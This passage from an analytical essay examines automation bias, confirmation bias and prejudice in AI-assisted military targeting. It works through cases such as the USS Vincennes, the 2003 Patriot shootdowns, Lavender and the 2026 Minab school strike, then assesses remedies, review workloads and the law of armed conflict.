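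One officer did tell the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the plane was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. The large screens couldn't display changing altitudes, but the officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on his own console. He didn't check it, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. He trusted a shipmate too much, and a quick look at his console would have corrected the mistake.

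Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony and the tapes disagreed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The crew had reason to expect hostile aircraft because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

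The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a simpler explanation for the reported descent. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got was correct for the jet, which was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's data offer some support for this. They place the new 4474 about 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots, and the Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner's real speed was about 380. But Fogarty concluded that the numbers had not crossed over on the data link between the ships. He thought the coordinator might have misread his console, or read out distances that others took for altitudes.

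If the renumbering caused the report, then much of what psychologists have blamed on the crew's expectations was due to a badly designed display. Expectations may still have mattered, because several people had just seen the plane climbing, yet when it was suddenly reported to be diving, nobody the captain listened to found the change odd enough to check.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Without the F-14 tag, the plane would still have been "assumed hostile". It was also flying towards the ship and didn't answer warnings. Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes.

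Crowe's argument makes the starting label more important, because once a crew assumes that a plane is hostile until proven otherwise, weak clues are enough to sustain the assumption. Five of the nine warnings to Flight 655 went out on a military channel, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian one. Silence was therefore roughly what you would expect from either an airliner or an attacker. The crew also detected no radar signals from the plane, but reasoned that an F-14 can fly with its radar off, much as the drone crew in Uruzgan explained away the missing rifles.

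The clearest deference to a machine that day was on another ship, the frigate USS Sides. Its captain watched the plane climb and judged it to be an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his. The radar did give a better picture, but the Vincennes's crew weren't using what it showed.

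The mistake also spread up the chain of command. The regional commander agreed that the Vincennes could engage an "F-14" because he had no usable live data to check the identification. Crowe then told the public that the plane had been diving outside its usual air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. The tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor. They are strong evidence of what the machine recorded, but why people misreported it remains partly a matter of opinion.

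### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, operators of American Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was attacking them. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile.

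The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which might have connected it to people who could see more of the airspace. The US Defense Science Board criticised largely automatic operation in which soldiers learned to trust the software.

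These were commission errors, but they show automation bias only if the soldiers trusted the classification more than its accuracy justified. The number of friendly flights gives one reason to think they did. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly jet in 10,000 for a missile, 20,000 friendly jets fly past, and the enemy fires one missile, which the software correctly identifies. The software will raise three alarms, two of them false. A crew that has heard only that the system rarely makes mistakes will expect nearly every alarm to be real. These numbers are invented, but coalition aircraft flew over Iraq in large numbers in 2003, while the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground.

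However, the crews had very little time, no clear view of the aircraft, and good reason to think waiting could kill them. They might have fired just as quickly on a report from another soldier. The inquiries therefore support automation bias as part of the explanation, but they do not show that the crews would have been more sceptical of a person.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system reportedly proposes buildings to attack, while Lavender reportedly marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The main account of Lavender comes from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) summarises the magazine's claim that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. According to *+972*,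 officers spent only seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man.

Even if officers always checked properly that a target was male, the check could remove very few mistakes. Suppose Lavender flags 100 people and 10 of them are not fighters. If one of the 10 is a woman, the officer rejects her and approves the other 99, of whom nine are not fighters. The error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. The check can't help a man who shares a fighter's name or has been given a fighter's old phone. A 10% error rate also wouldn't include relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system had identified correctly.

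The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts have to examine each target independently. The two versions conflict, but their claims about the reviews could both be true, because an army can require independent examination and still have officers who skip it when the queue is long. Neither side has published records of how long the reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected.

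Kahn and colleagues add in a footnote that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. The footnote may correct the early reports, but it isn't a full rebuttal, because they leave the wider controversy outside the scope of their paper.

The choice of score threshold can affect the number of errors more than human review does. In a hypothetical example, a system scores 1,000 people above 0.9, of whom 950 are fighters, and another 2,000 between 0.7 and 0.9, of whom 1,500 are fighters. If a commander sets the threshold at 0.9, the list includes 50 people who are not fighters. Lowering it to 0.7 raises that number to 550. If careful reviewers catch a fifth of the errors in both cases, the number still rises from 40 to 440.

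An officer who knows the error rate and approves every name because the commander has accepted that rate is following a rule, not showing automation bias. Both explanations could apply in Gaza, since a commander who wants more targets has a reason to lower the threshold and to hurry the reviews.

Less public information is available about Gospel's accuracy than about its speed. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts used to find roughly 50 targets in a year, and with AI they have reportedly found up to 100 in a day. The higher rate is 730 times the old one, so if the same number of staff had previously spent 40 hours on each target, they would now have just over three minutes. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told the same outlet that AI leaves humans responsible for mistakes but can keep them from feeling responsible, which could make them readier to use force. This danger would exist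 even if an officer judged the system's accuracy perfectly.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the public detail comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on accounts from anonymous officials. It reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Arab News reports at least 168 dead.

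The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, builders had walled it off and given it separate entrances, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began.

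A preliminary American review in March blamed "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that the targeting staff used a picture about seven years old in which the school didn't appear. But a picture from 2019 ought to show the playground that was visible in 2018. Either the staff's picture was somewhat older than that, which would be stale data, or someone mistook a football pitch for part of a naval base, which could be confirmation bias.

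The Maven Smart System was central to the campaign. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The site was already in the military's database, and the published accounts don't explain whether software ranked it, a person selected it on the screen, or both, so they don't establish that an AI model nominated the school. The United States has not officially disclosed whether it used AI in this strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has confirmed only that his forces used various AI tools and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

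The strongest evidence of automation bias is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. If the staff saw no warning and therefore skipped a check, they made an omission error. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that finding flaws in the underlying intelligence isn't its responsibility and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, the staff may have relied on Maven too much, because people can over-rely on a system that works as designed if they think it does a job it wasn't built to do.

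After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The staff's belief about Maven is therefore partly correct now, although nobody has published how many errors it misses.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all help approve a target, but their checks add little if they all rest on the same evidence. The same problem arises when agencies share one chatbot. Suppose five reviewers each have a 70% chance of noticing that a site is no longer military. If each looks at fresh evidence and their chances are independent, all five miss the mistake about once in 400 times. If they all read the same outdated record, they miss it nearly every time.

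Comparing the targets with recent images would have been feasible. At half an hour per site, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Earlier staff cuts and the rush to finish the target list in late February made this harder. The Pentagon had reduced its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school, though the officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the mistake.

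Other news outlets have repeated these findings, but they mostly rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon's report could settle much more, because its investigators can see who entered, ranked and approved the target. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

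### Which bias do the cases support?

| Case | What the machine showed | What people concluded | Bias alleged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing plane of unknown type | A diving F-14 | Expectation overriding the data | Strong on the data, weaker on the cause |
| Patriot | Allied jets, classified as missiles | They were under attack | Automation bias | Official inquiries, but no test of how crews treat human advice |
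| Lavender | People marked as suspected fighters | The targets were valid | Automation bias | Anonymous accounts, which the military denies |
| Minab | A school listed as a military site | The target was valid | Automation bias, through a missing alert | Anonymous officials and an unpublished report |

The Patriot shootdowns are the best evidence of automation bias, because the system's output was wrong and people acted on it. Minab may become a second example if the Pentagon's report confirms that staff skipped checks because Maven raised no alarm. Until then, stale data explain more of what happened, since the same record could have misled staff working entirely on paper. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, that case mainly illustrates a rule about how many mistakes commanders would accept.

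The Vincennes is the clearest example of expectation overriding a machine, but overriding a machine is sometimes right. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Like the crew of the Vincennes, Petrov trusted his idea of how an enemy behaves over the machine's report. His idea happened to be good, and it also led him to wait, which left time to discover a mistake.

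None of the cases shows whether the operators would have treated another nationality differently. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack from Iran, but Iranian boats were shooting at them. To find prejudice, you would need to compare their response with how they treated a plane from a friendly country that behaved the same way. Fogarty's inquiry records one incident that comes close. On 8 June 1988, the American frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered and turned as the ship told him to, which nearly caused a collision with another airliner. This American crew was suspicious of a British plane too, but because the pilot replied, we don't know what they would have done if he had stayed silent.

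## What reduces these errors?

Several remedies change how people use a machine's advice, but most make people reject some good advice along with the bad. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Researchers most often measured automation bias by counting how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. That measure does not count the correct recommendations people reject, so an operator who ignored the machine completely would show no automation bias.

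Suppose a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 of them right, to an operator who follows everything. A remedy that makes the operator reject 20% of the wrong advice and 3% of the right advice prevents 20 mistakes but causes 27 new ones. An army might still want it, because a mistaken strike can be much worse than a missed launcher, but a test that counted only the prevented mistakes would miss the new ones. Nearly all the evidence on remedies comes from civilians, and most of the research on prejudice did not involve AI.

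### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to make operators record their own view before the machine shows its answer. This should weaken anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, and eight saw them only after writing a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a problem, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Nearly all of this difference came from non-urgent findings. On critical findings, the two groups were almost the same (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

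Participants who judged first did slightly better than the others when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91%. With so few participants, these small differences could be due to chance.

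The radiologists who judged first also revised only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI. An operator who has written "hostile" may be just as reluctant to change that answer when the AI's output is "harmless", so asking operators to judge first could strengthen confirmation bias.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found no lasting advantage in having people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing it, 66% got the case right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. At that step, 34% of those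 who saw the AI first were right, and the difference between the groups could be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people, also found no lasting advantage.

In the first experiment, only 17% of people accepted the machine's wrong verdict, and 39% gave the right one. The remaining 45% or so must have chosen "medium probability of guilt", the only other option. Although that would be a poor answer in a courtroom, it could give a targeting cell good reason to look again.

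An operator's first judgment, made before seeing the AI's answer, is most useful if somebody else reads it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should examine any disagreement. An army would also have to keep the AI's answer hidden until the operator has decided. If operators see only pictures that the detector has flagged, they know its answer before a yellow box marks the detection. The queue would therefore need to include some pictures that the detector did not flag, and reviewing these would take extra time.

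### Prompts that interrupt the operator

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt a quick judgment to make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors name an alternative illness. In a targeting cell, the software could block approval until the operator types an innocent explanation for what the picture shows. This would target confirmation bias as well as automation bias.

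In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

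| Share of meals | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing made people much better at choosing correctly when the AI was wrong, though they still did worse on those meals than people without an AI. Across all meals, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the overall figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have rejected more of the AI's good suggestions as well as more of its bad ones.

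None of the three designs did detectably better than the others. A 30-second wait is easy to build, but it adds 30 seconds to every decision. Asking the operator for an initial answer also takes time, but the operator would have spent part of that time looking at the picture anyway.

Users' dislike of these prompts may be a smaller obstacle than reviewers suggest. Romeo and Conti write that participants preferred the ordinary explanations and found forcing more demanding. In the published results, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but differences in preference and trust weren't statistically significant, and ratings of mental effort were almost identical. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, in Communications of the ACM, says professionals in high-stakes work may also accept more friction than shoppers do.

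A more serious worry is that forcing can fail in the kind of judgment that matters here. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI advice. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained more from forcing. A military unit can't staff every night shift with such people, and an operator who has typed an innocent explanation 300 times may start pasting in the same one.

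### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations often persuade operators to accept an AI's recommendation rather than helping them notice when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which coloured maps of the suspicious area improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged false diagnoses when it was wrong. This was probably because the radiologists looked at the coloured patch and neglected the rest of the image. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues also found that explanations didn't reduce the bias and sometimes increased it, although people worked faster and were often more accurate overall.

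Explanations can still help. In five experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The tasks were mazes, where following a drawn route is much faster than finding one.

By this rule, "launcher: tubes visible at the rear" is a good explanation because the operator can look at the rear. "Hostile: pattern of movement" is a bad one because, to check it, the operator would have to find out how everyone else in the district moves. Claims about people are usually more like the second example.

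Giving operators only part of an explanation seems to help less than giving them all of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants found the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more.

There is some evidence that confidence scores help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing the model's confidence improved people's calibration. But if a score of 0.7 for a vehicle means the model is right seven times in ten in one province and five times in ten in the next, an operator who sees the score will trust the model too much in the second province. The score also shouldn't replace the details behind it. In a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people checked less when the dashboard combined skills, education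 and personality into one number, though their decisions didn't get measurably worse.

### Practice with failures, and teaching about AI

Letting operators experience a system's failure during training may reduce some errors more than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated alarm that also diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others only heard that this could happen. Those who had experienced a miss later made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely as the others to act on a wrong diagnosis.

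People seem to learn about the particular kind of failure they have experienced. To prevent both omission and commission errors, an army would therefore have to include both missed launchers and falsely labelled tractors in its exercises. To address bias about people, the exercises should also include cases where the system wrongly flags members of several groups. Otherwise, operators may learn to doubt the system only when it flags people like themselves.

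The timing of failures matters too. In another experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, while people who first saw its strengths relied on it too much. A first lesson that shows only failures could produce algorithm aversion that lasts for years, so an exercise should end by telling operators how often the system is right in real use.

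An older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Given Bahner's result, that is probably too pessimistic about what training can reduce, but it's a good reason not to rely on a briefing.

The evidence that general education about AI reduces these errors is weaker than its popularity suggests. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* covers a study that compared cadets with civilians but didn't test anyone before and after a course, so the study can't support the headline. There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject helps. Romeo and Conti report that among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept a wrong AI assessment. In another study, students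 who received extra information about lending relied less on an AI's wrong predictions about loans. Similarly, a week learning what local farm machinery looks like from above might help an analyst more than a week on neural networks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role and that units renew their certification regularly. Whether this reduces errors depends on what the examination includes, because a candidate who can define automation bias may still accept a wrong label from an AI system.

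### Training against bias about people

Teaching operators about a machine won't correct what they believe about Afghans or young men. Implicit-bias training tries to weaken such associations, for example by having people practise linking a group with positive words or examples. Forscher and colleagues found that these exercises often change people's scores on bias tests without changing their behaviour, and the benefit of practice in Correll's shooting game was gone after 48 hours. A one-day course before a nine-month deployment therefore seems unlikely to be worth the time, and it could do harm if operators finish it believing they are unbiased.

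Computer games have worked better against errors of reasoning. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested games intended to reduce biases that matter in intelligence analysis. Players faced choices that tempted them into errors such as confirmation bias, then got feedback on their errors. A single session reduced these biases, and the improvement was still present at a later follow-up. One game also addressed the tendency to assume that other people share your own thoughts, which is close to mirror-imaging. The tests measured general reasoning, not decisions about an AI's output, so the benefit may not carry over to those decisions. Players who learn to distrust first impressions might also become slow to accept correct ones.

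Intelligence agencies have long taught Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a pen-and-paper method. The analyst lists several explanations, checks every piece of evidence against each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the fertiliser delivery example, the walls and the night-time lorry fit both farming and bomb-making, so they shouldn't count as evidence for either.

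This is a sensible way to fight confirmation bias, but Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who had just learned the method were no more accurate than analysts who hadn't. A likely weakness is that the method can't supply missing knowledge. An analyst who doesn't know that farmers take deliveries at night will mark the lorry as evidence against farming, and the completed table will make that mistake look well supported.

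### Changing what operators see and whom they ask

If training can't remove an association, an army can try to avoid triggering it. The screen could replace a man's name and mosque with a number, or show a vehicle's contents without its driver. The operator then can't apply a lower threshold to one ethnic group, unless the village or clothing reveals the group.

Hiding a person's group makes the operator's estimates less accurate when hostility rates differ between groups. With the imaginary detector from the earlier examples, a flagged person has a 50% chance of being hostile in a group where 10% are hostile, and a 79% chance where 30% are. An operator who can't see the group and assumes the average rate of 20% will give every flagged person a 69% chance. If the strike threshold is 65%, the operator would strike flagged people in the more peaceful group, half of whom are harmless. Hiding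 attributes is safest when the groups are equally dangerous or when nobody knows the true rates well enough to use them.

Some attributes also protect people. Software that blurred age and sex would have hidden the children in the Uruzgan convoy. An army would do better to hide names and sects while leaving visible anything that suggests a child, a patient or a family.

A cultural adviser works in the opposite way, by adding knowledge. The most useful question to ask an adviser is how often harmless people do the things that look suspicious. In the earlier pickup truck example, five ordinary habits raised an operator's suspicion from 10% to 78%. If the adviser explains that villagers do all these things nearly as often as fighters, so that each clue multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the estimate rises to 15%.

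Advisers can also be wrong, and the Afghan forces at Khod helped confirm the mistake about the convoy. It may help to ask advisers before they hear what the operator suspects. "Do families here travel before dawn?" can get a more useful answer than "Is this the Taliban?" Advisers may also be prejudiced against a rival ethnic group, so a unit needs more than one.

Mixed teams bring in disagreement, as do red teams, whose job is to argue against the favoured view. Heng argues that governments need more of this kind of challenge as they use AI in decisions about going to war, but he proposes research questions and doesn't test a remedy. The closest experimental evidence is in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Whether the second opinion came from a person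 or another model made no detectable difference. A red team that objects to every flag could therefore make a unit miss real attacks, or the unit may learn to ignore the red team.

### Auditing who gets the benefit of the doubt

An audit looks for the effects of a bias without having to find out what anyone believes. The obvious method is to count how often operators override the machine for each group, but high agreement is hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed with a prison risk score only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have deferred blindly to the score, but if most inmates had low scores that were correct, officials could have agreed with nearly all of those for good reason.

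Auditors need cases in which they know the right answer. They could add to the normal queue old flags that investigators have since proved false, making sure that none could lead to a strike. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 false flags on one group and 15 of 50 on another, the gap of 30 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a smaller gap would take several hundred flags per group. Auditors should also include real threats, because a reviewer could catch every false flag by rejecting everything.

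The test flags must be equally hard for both groups. Otherwise, auditors may mistake the effect of a blurred photograph for reviewer bias. Commanders should also avoid setting a target for equal approval rates, because operators could meet it by approving flags on harmless people in one group or ignoring threats in the other. CSET recommends that units appoint officers to record AI flaws and user mistakes. These officers could also keep the audit results. None of this evidence establishes that military audits reduce bias, but without audits a commander wouldn't know whether the other remedies had worked.

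### One flag, from screen to approval

A hypothetical procedure shows how the remedies could work together and what drawbacks they would have. In this example, a detector has found a possible rocket launcher under netting beside a barn.

| Step | Staff time | Main target | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the picture without a label and record a probability | 25 seconds | Automation bias | Rejecting good advice |
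| See the label, its score and the features behind it, then revise | 15 seconds | Algorithm aversion, double counting | Unwarranted trust |
| Write the best innocent explanation and a fact that would test it | 40 seconds | Confirmation bias, cultural assumptions | Missing a real threat |
| Check a recent image and the date of the record | 60 seconds | Stale data, omission errors | Acting too late |
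| A second reviewer judges without seeing the first verdict | 40 seconds | Copying a colleague's mistake | Acting too late |

The first reviewer sees only a long shape and writes an estimate of 40%. The model's label then appears with a score of 0.7, and the screen shows that the model used the vehicle's length and outline. The reviewer raises the estimate only to 60% because they had already considered the outline. The vehicle could be a farm lorry under a sunshade, and an unobstructed view of the back would show whether it is. An image from an hour earlier shows the netting pulled aside and a row of tubes. The second reviewer looks at the same images and independently writes 90%. The commander receives both estimates, the reasons for them and the image, instead of the word "confirmed", and approves the target if the strike also meets the other requirements.

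All this takes three minutes of staff time, not counting the commander's. The times are guesses, but *Who Goes First?* suggests that the first step may not add much. Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first took a median of 152 seconds per image, compared with 139 for the others, and the researchers couldn't detect a real difference.

Now suppose that flags arrive at the rate Army leaders hope to handle, 1,000 an hour, in a cell of 20 people. The load on the reviewers is:

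load = (flags per hour × seconds per flag) ÷ (reviewers × 3,600) = (1,000 × 180) ÷ (20 × 3,600) = 2.5

When the ratio of incoming flags to review capacity is above 1, the queue keeps growing. If 1,000 flags arrive each hour and 20 reviewers can clear 400, the backlog reaches 4,800 after an eight-hour shift, and a new flag waits 12 hours for review. By then, a flagged launcher will have left, and a tractor may be parked in its place. Fifty reviewers would only just keep up, with no time for breaks or a sudden rush.

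If unreviewed flags go through automatically, and half of all flags are wrong, the overflow produces 300 wrong nominations an hour. A rule against attacking unreviewed targets prevents this but leaves real launchers free to fire. Staff may also quietly skip steps to keep up. This would be worse than an official shortcut because the commander would still believe five checks had been done.

A better compromise would be to apply the first two steps, which take 40 seconds, to every flag and discard the weak ones. That leaves enough time to finish the remaining steps for about 228 flags an hour, so the plan works if the first two steps remove at least 77% of all flags. If more than 228 an hour remain, the cell shouldn't pick the ones that "feel" most hostile, because it would then direct most of its strikes at whichever group it already suspects. It could instead raise the detector's score threshold,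 rank flags by an agreed measure of danger, or choose at random.

When time is short, it is probably a mistake to cut the operator's first look, before the AI's label appears. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 40 people in which participants stayed closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time after it appeared, and trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to look beforehand. These effects depended on the task, and trusting their own judgment helps operators only when they are right.

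### Should the machine decide more?

Some people would rather leave more of the decision to the machine, because operators bring their own prejudices to its output and don't have time to check it. A UK government note from May 2024 says that military data now arrive faster than people can use them to make good decisions. It describes a scale from human-only to fully machine decisions and predicts that machines will take a larger part, while people concentrate on uncertainty and creative judgment.

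The best argument for letting the AI act without human review is about fairness as well as speed. A program can apply the same threshold to a Hazara farmer and a Pashtun farmer, even at four in the morning after ten false flags in a row. Testers can run it on thousands of cases and, if it treats a group unfairly, change it everywhere at once. They can't do that with a few hundred tired officers. Human review can also add mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI alone reported 6% of absent findings as present, compared with 8% and 9% for the two groups of radiologists who had its help. If those false alarms had been strikes, more harmless people would have died with human review than without it.

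The first objection is to how that study measured accuracy. The AI was 94% accurate, but only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a program that reported nothing would have scored 93%. The study at least had a majority vote of radiologists to compare the AI's answers with. In war, the answers treated as correct often come from earlier operators, so an AI could score well by copying their prejudices.

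Machines also repeat the same mistake more consistently than a group of analysts does. Suppose four of 20 analysts mistake a common irrigation pump for a mortar. If the 20 divide 1,000 pumps equally, they will mislabel 200. If another analyst, chosen at random, then checks each label, only about 32 of those errors will remain. A model that makes this mistake may mislabel all 1,000, and running it again won't correct them. The developers can fix the problem permanently once they discover it, but in a war they may not discover it until people have been killed because of it.

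Whether a machine should decide alone should therefore depend on the task. There is a strong case for letting it decide whether an object is a ship, if testers can regularly compare its answers with independent evidence from each region where the army uses it. The case is weak for deciding whether a man is hostile, because the truth may never be known and the categories already contain assumptions about him. For tasks between these extremes, an army can give the machine more power to stop a strike than to start one. For example, a program that detects two figures the height of children could delay the attack until someone other than the pilot has checked.

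This arrangement would sometimes delay a justified strike and put soldiers in danger. It could also cause new omission errors if staff assume the program has approved every strike it doesn't stop, as may have happened with Maven before the Minab strike. The screen should list what the program checked and what it couldn't see, so that staff aren't reassured by "no children detected" when a roof hides half the courtyard.

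## What do law and policy require of the person who reads the output?

Checking a flagged target again may be a legal duty as well as a good habit. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. None of its rules mentions bias, but an operator who misreads an output can break several of them. International and American policy documents do mention bias, though mostly bias in the software, and some of the most detailed ones don't cover systems that only give advice.

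### Three duties and one farmhouse

Distinction means that a force may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

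Suppose a decision-support system flags a farmhouse as a temporary command post because a dozen men with rifles have arrived there at dusk. They have come for a wedding, and men in this district bring rifles to weddings. The operator assumes that nobody would take a rifle to a family occasion and reports a command post. If the commander then orders a strike, it will hit civilians, which is the harm the principle of distinction exists to prevent. The operator also failed to take precautions by not asking an interpreter in the next room, who could have explained the custom in a minute, because the answer seemed obvious.

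Suppose the house really is a command post, and 14 people live next door. The software estimates civilian presence from phone signals, and only two of the neighbours have phones. The operator believes any family would have fled from armed men, so an estimate of two sounds right. The commander therefore weighs the command post against two possible deaths instead of 14. The law sets no fixed ratio, so the commander might have approved the strike anyway, but the proportionality assessment used the wrong number. SIPRI warns that using phone activity in this way can miss people with little access to phones.

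Distinction also protects people who surrender. At SIPRI's workshop, experts discussed a weapon that recognised surrender only when people held their arms above their heads, although gestures of surrender vary between cultures. An operator who knows only that gesture could fail to recognise others. Operators can misread disability too, for example when a deaf man does not respond to a shouted warning. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict, so operators might misinterpret the behaviour of more people.

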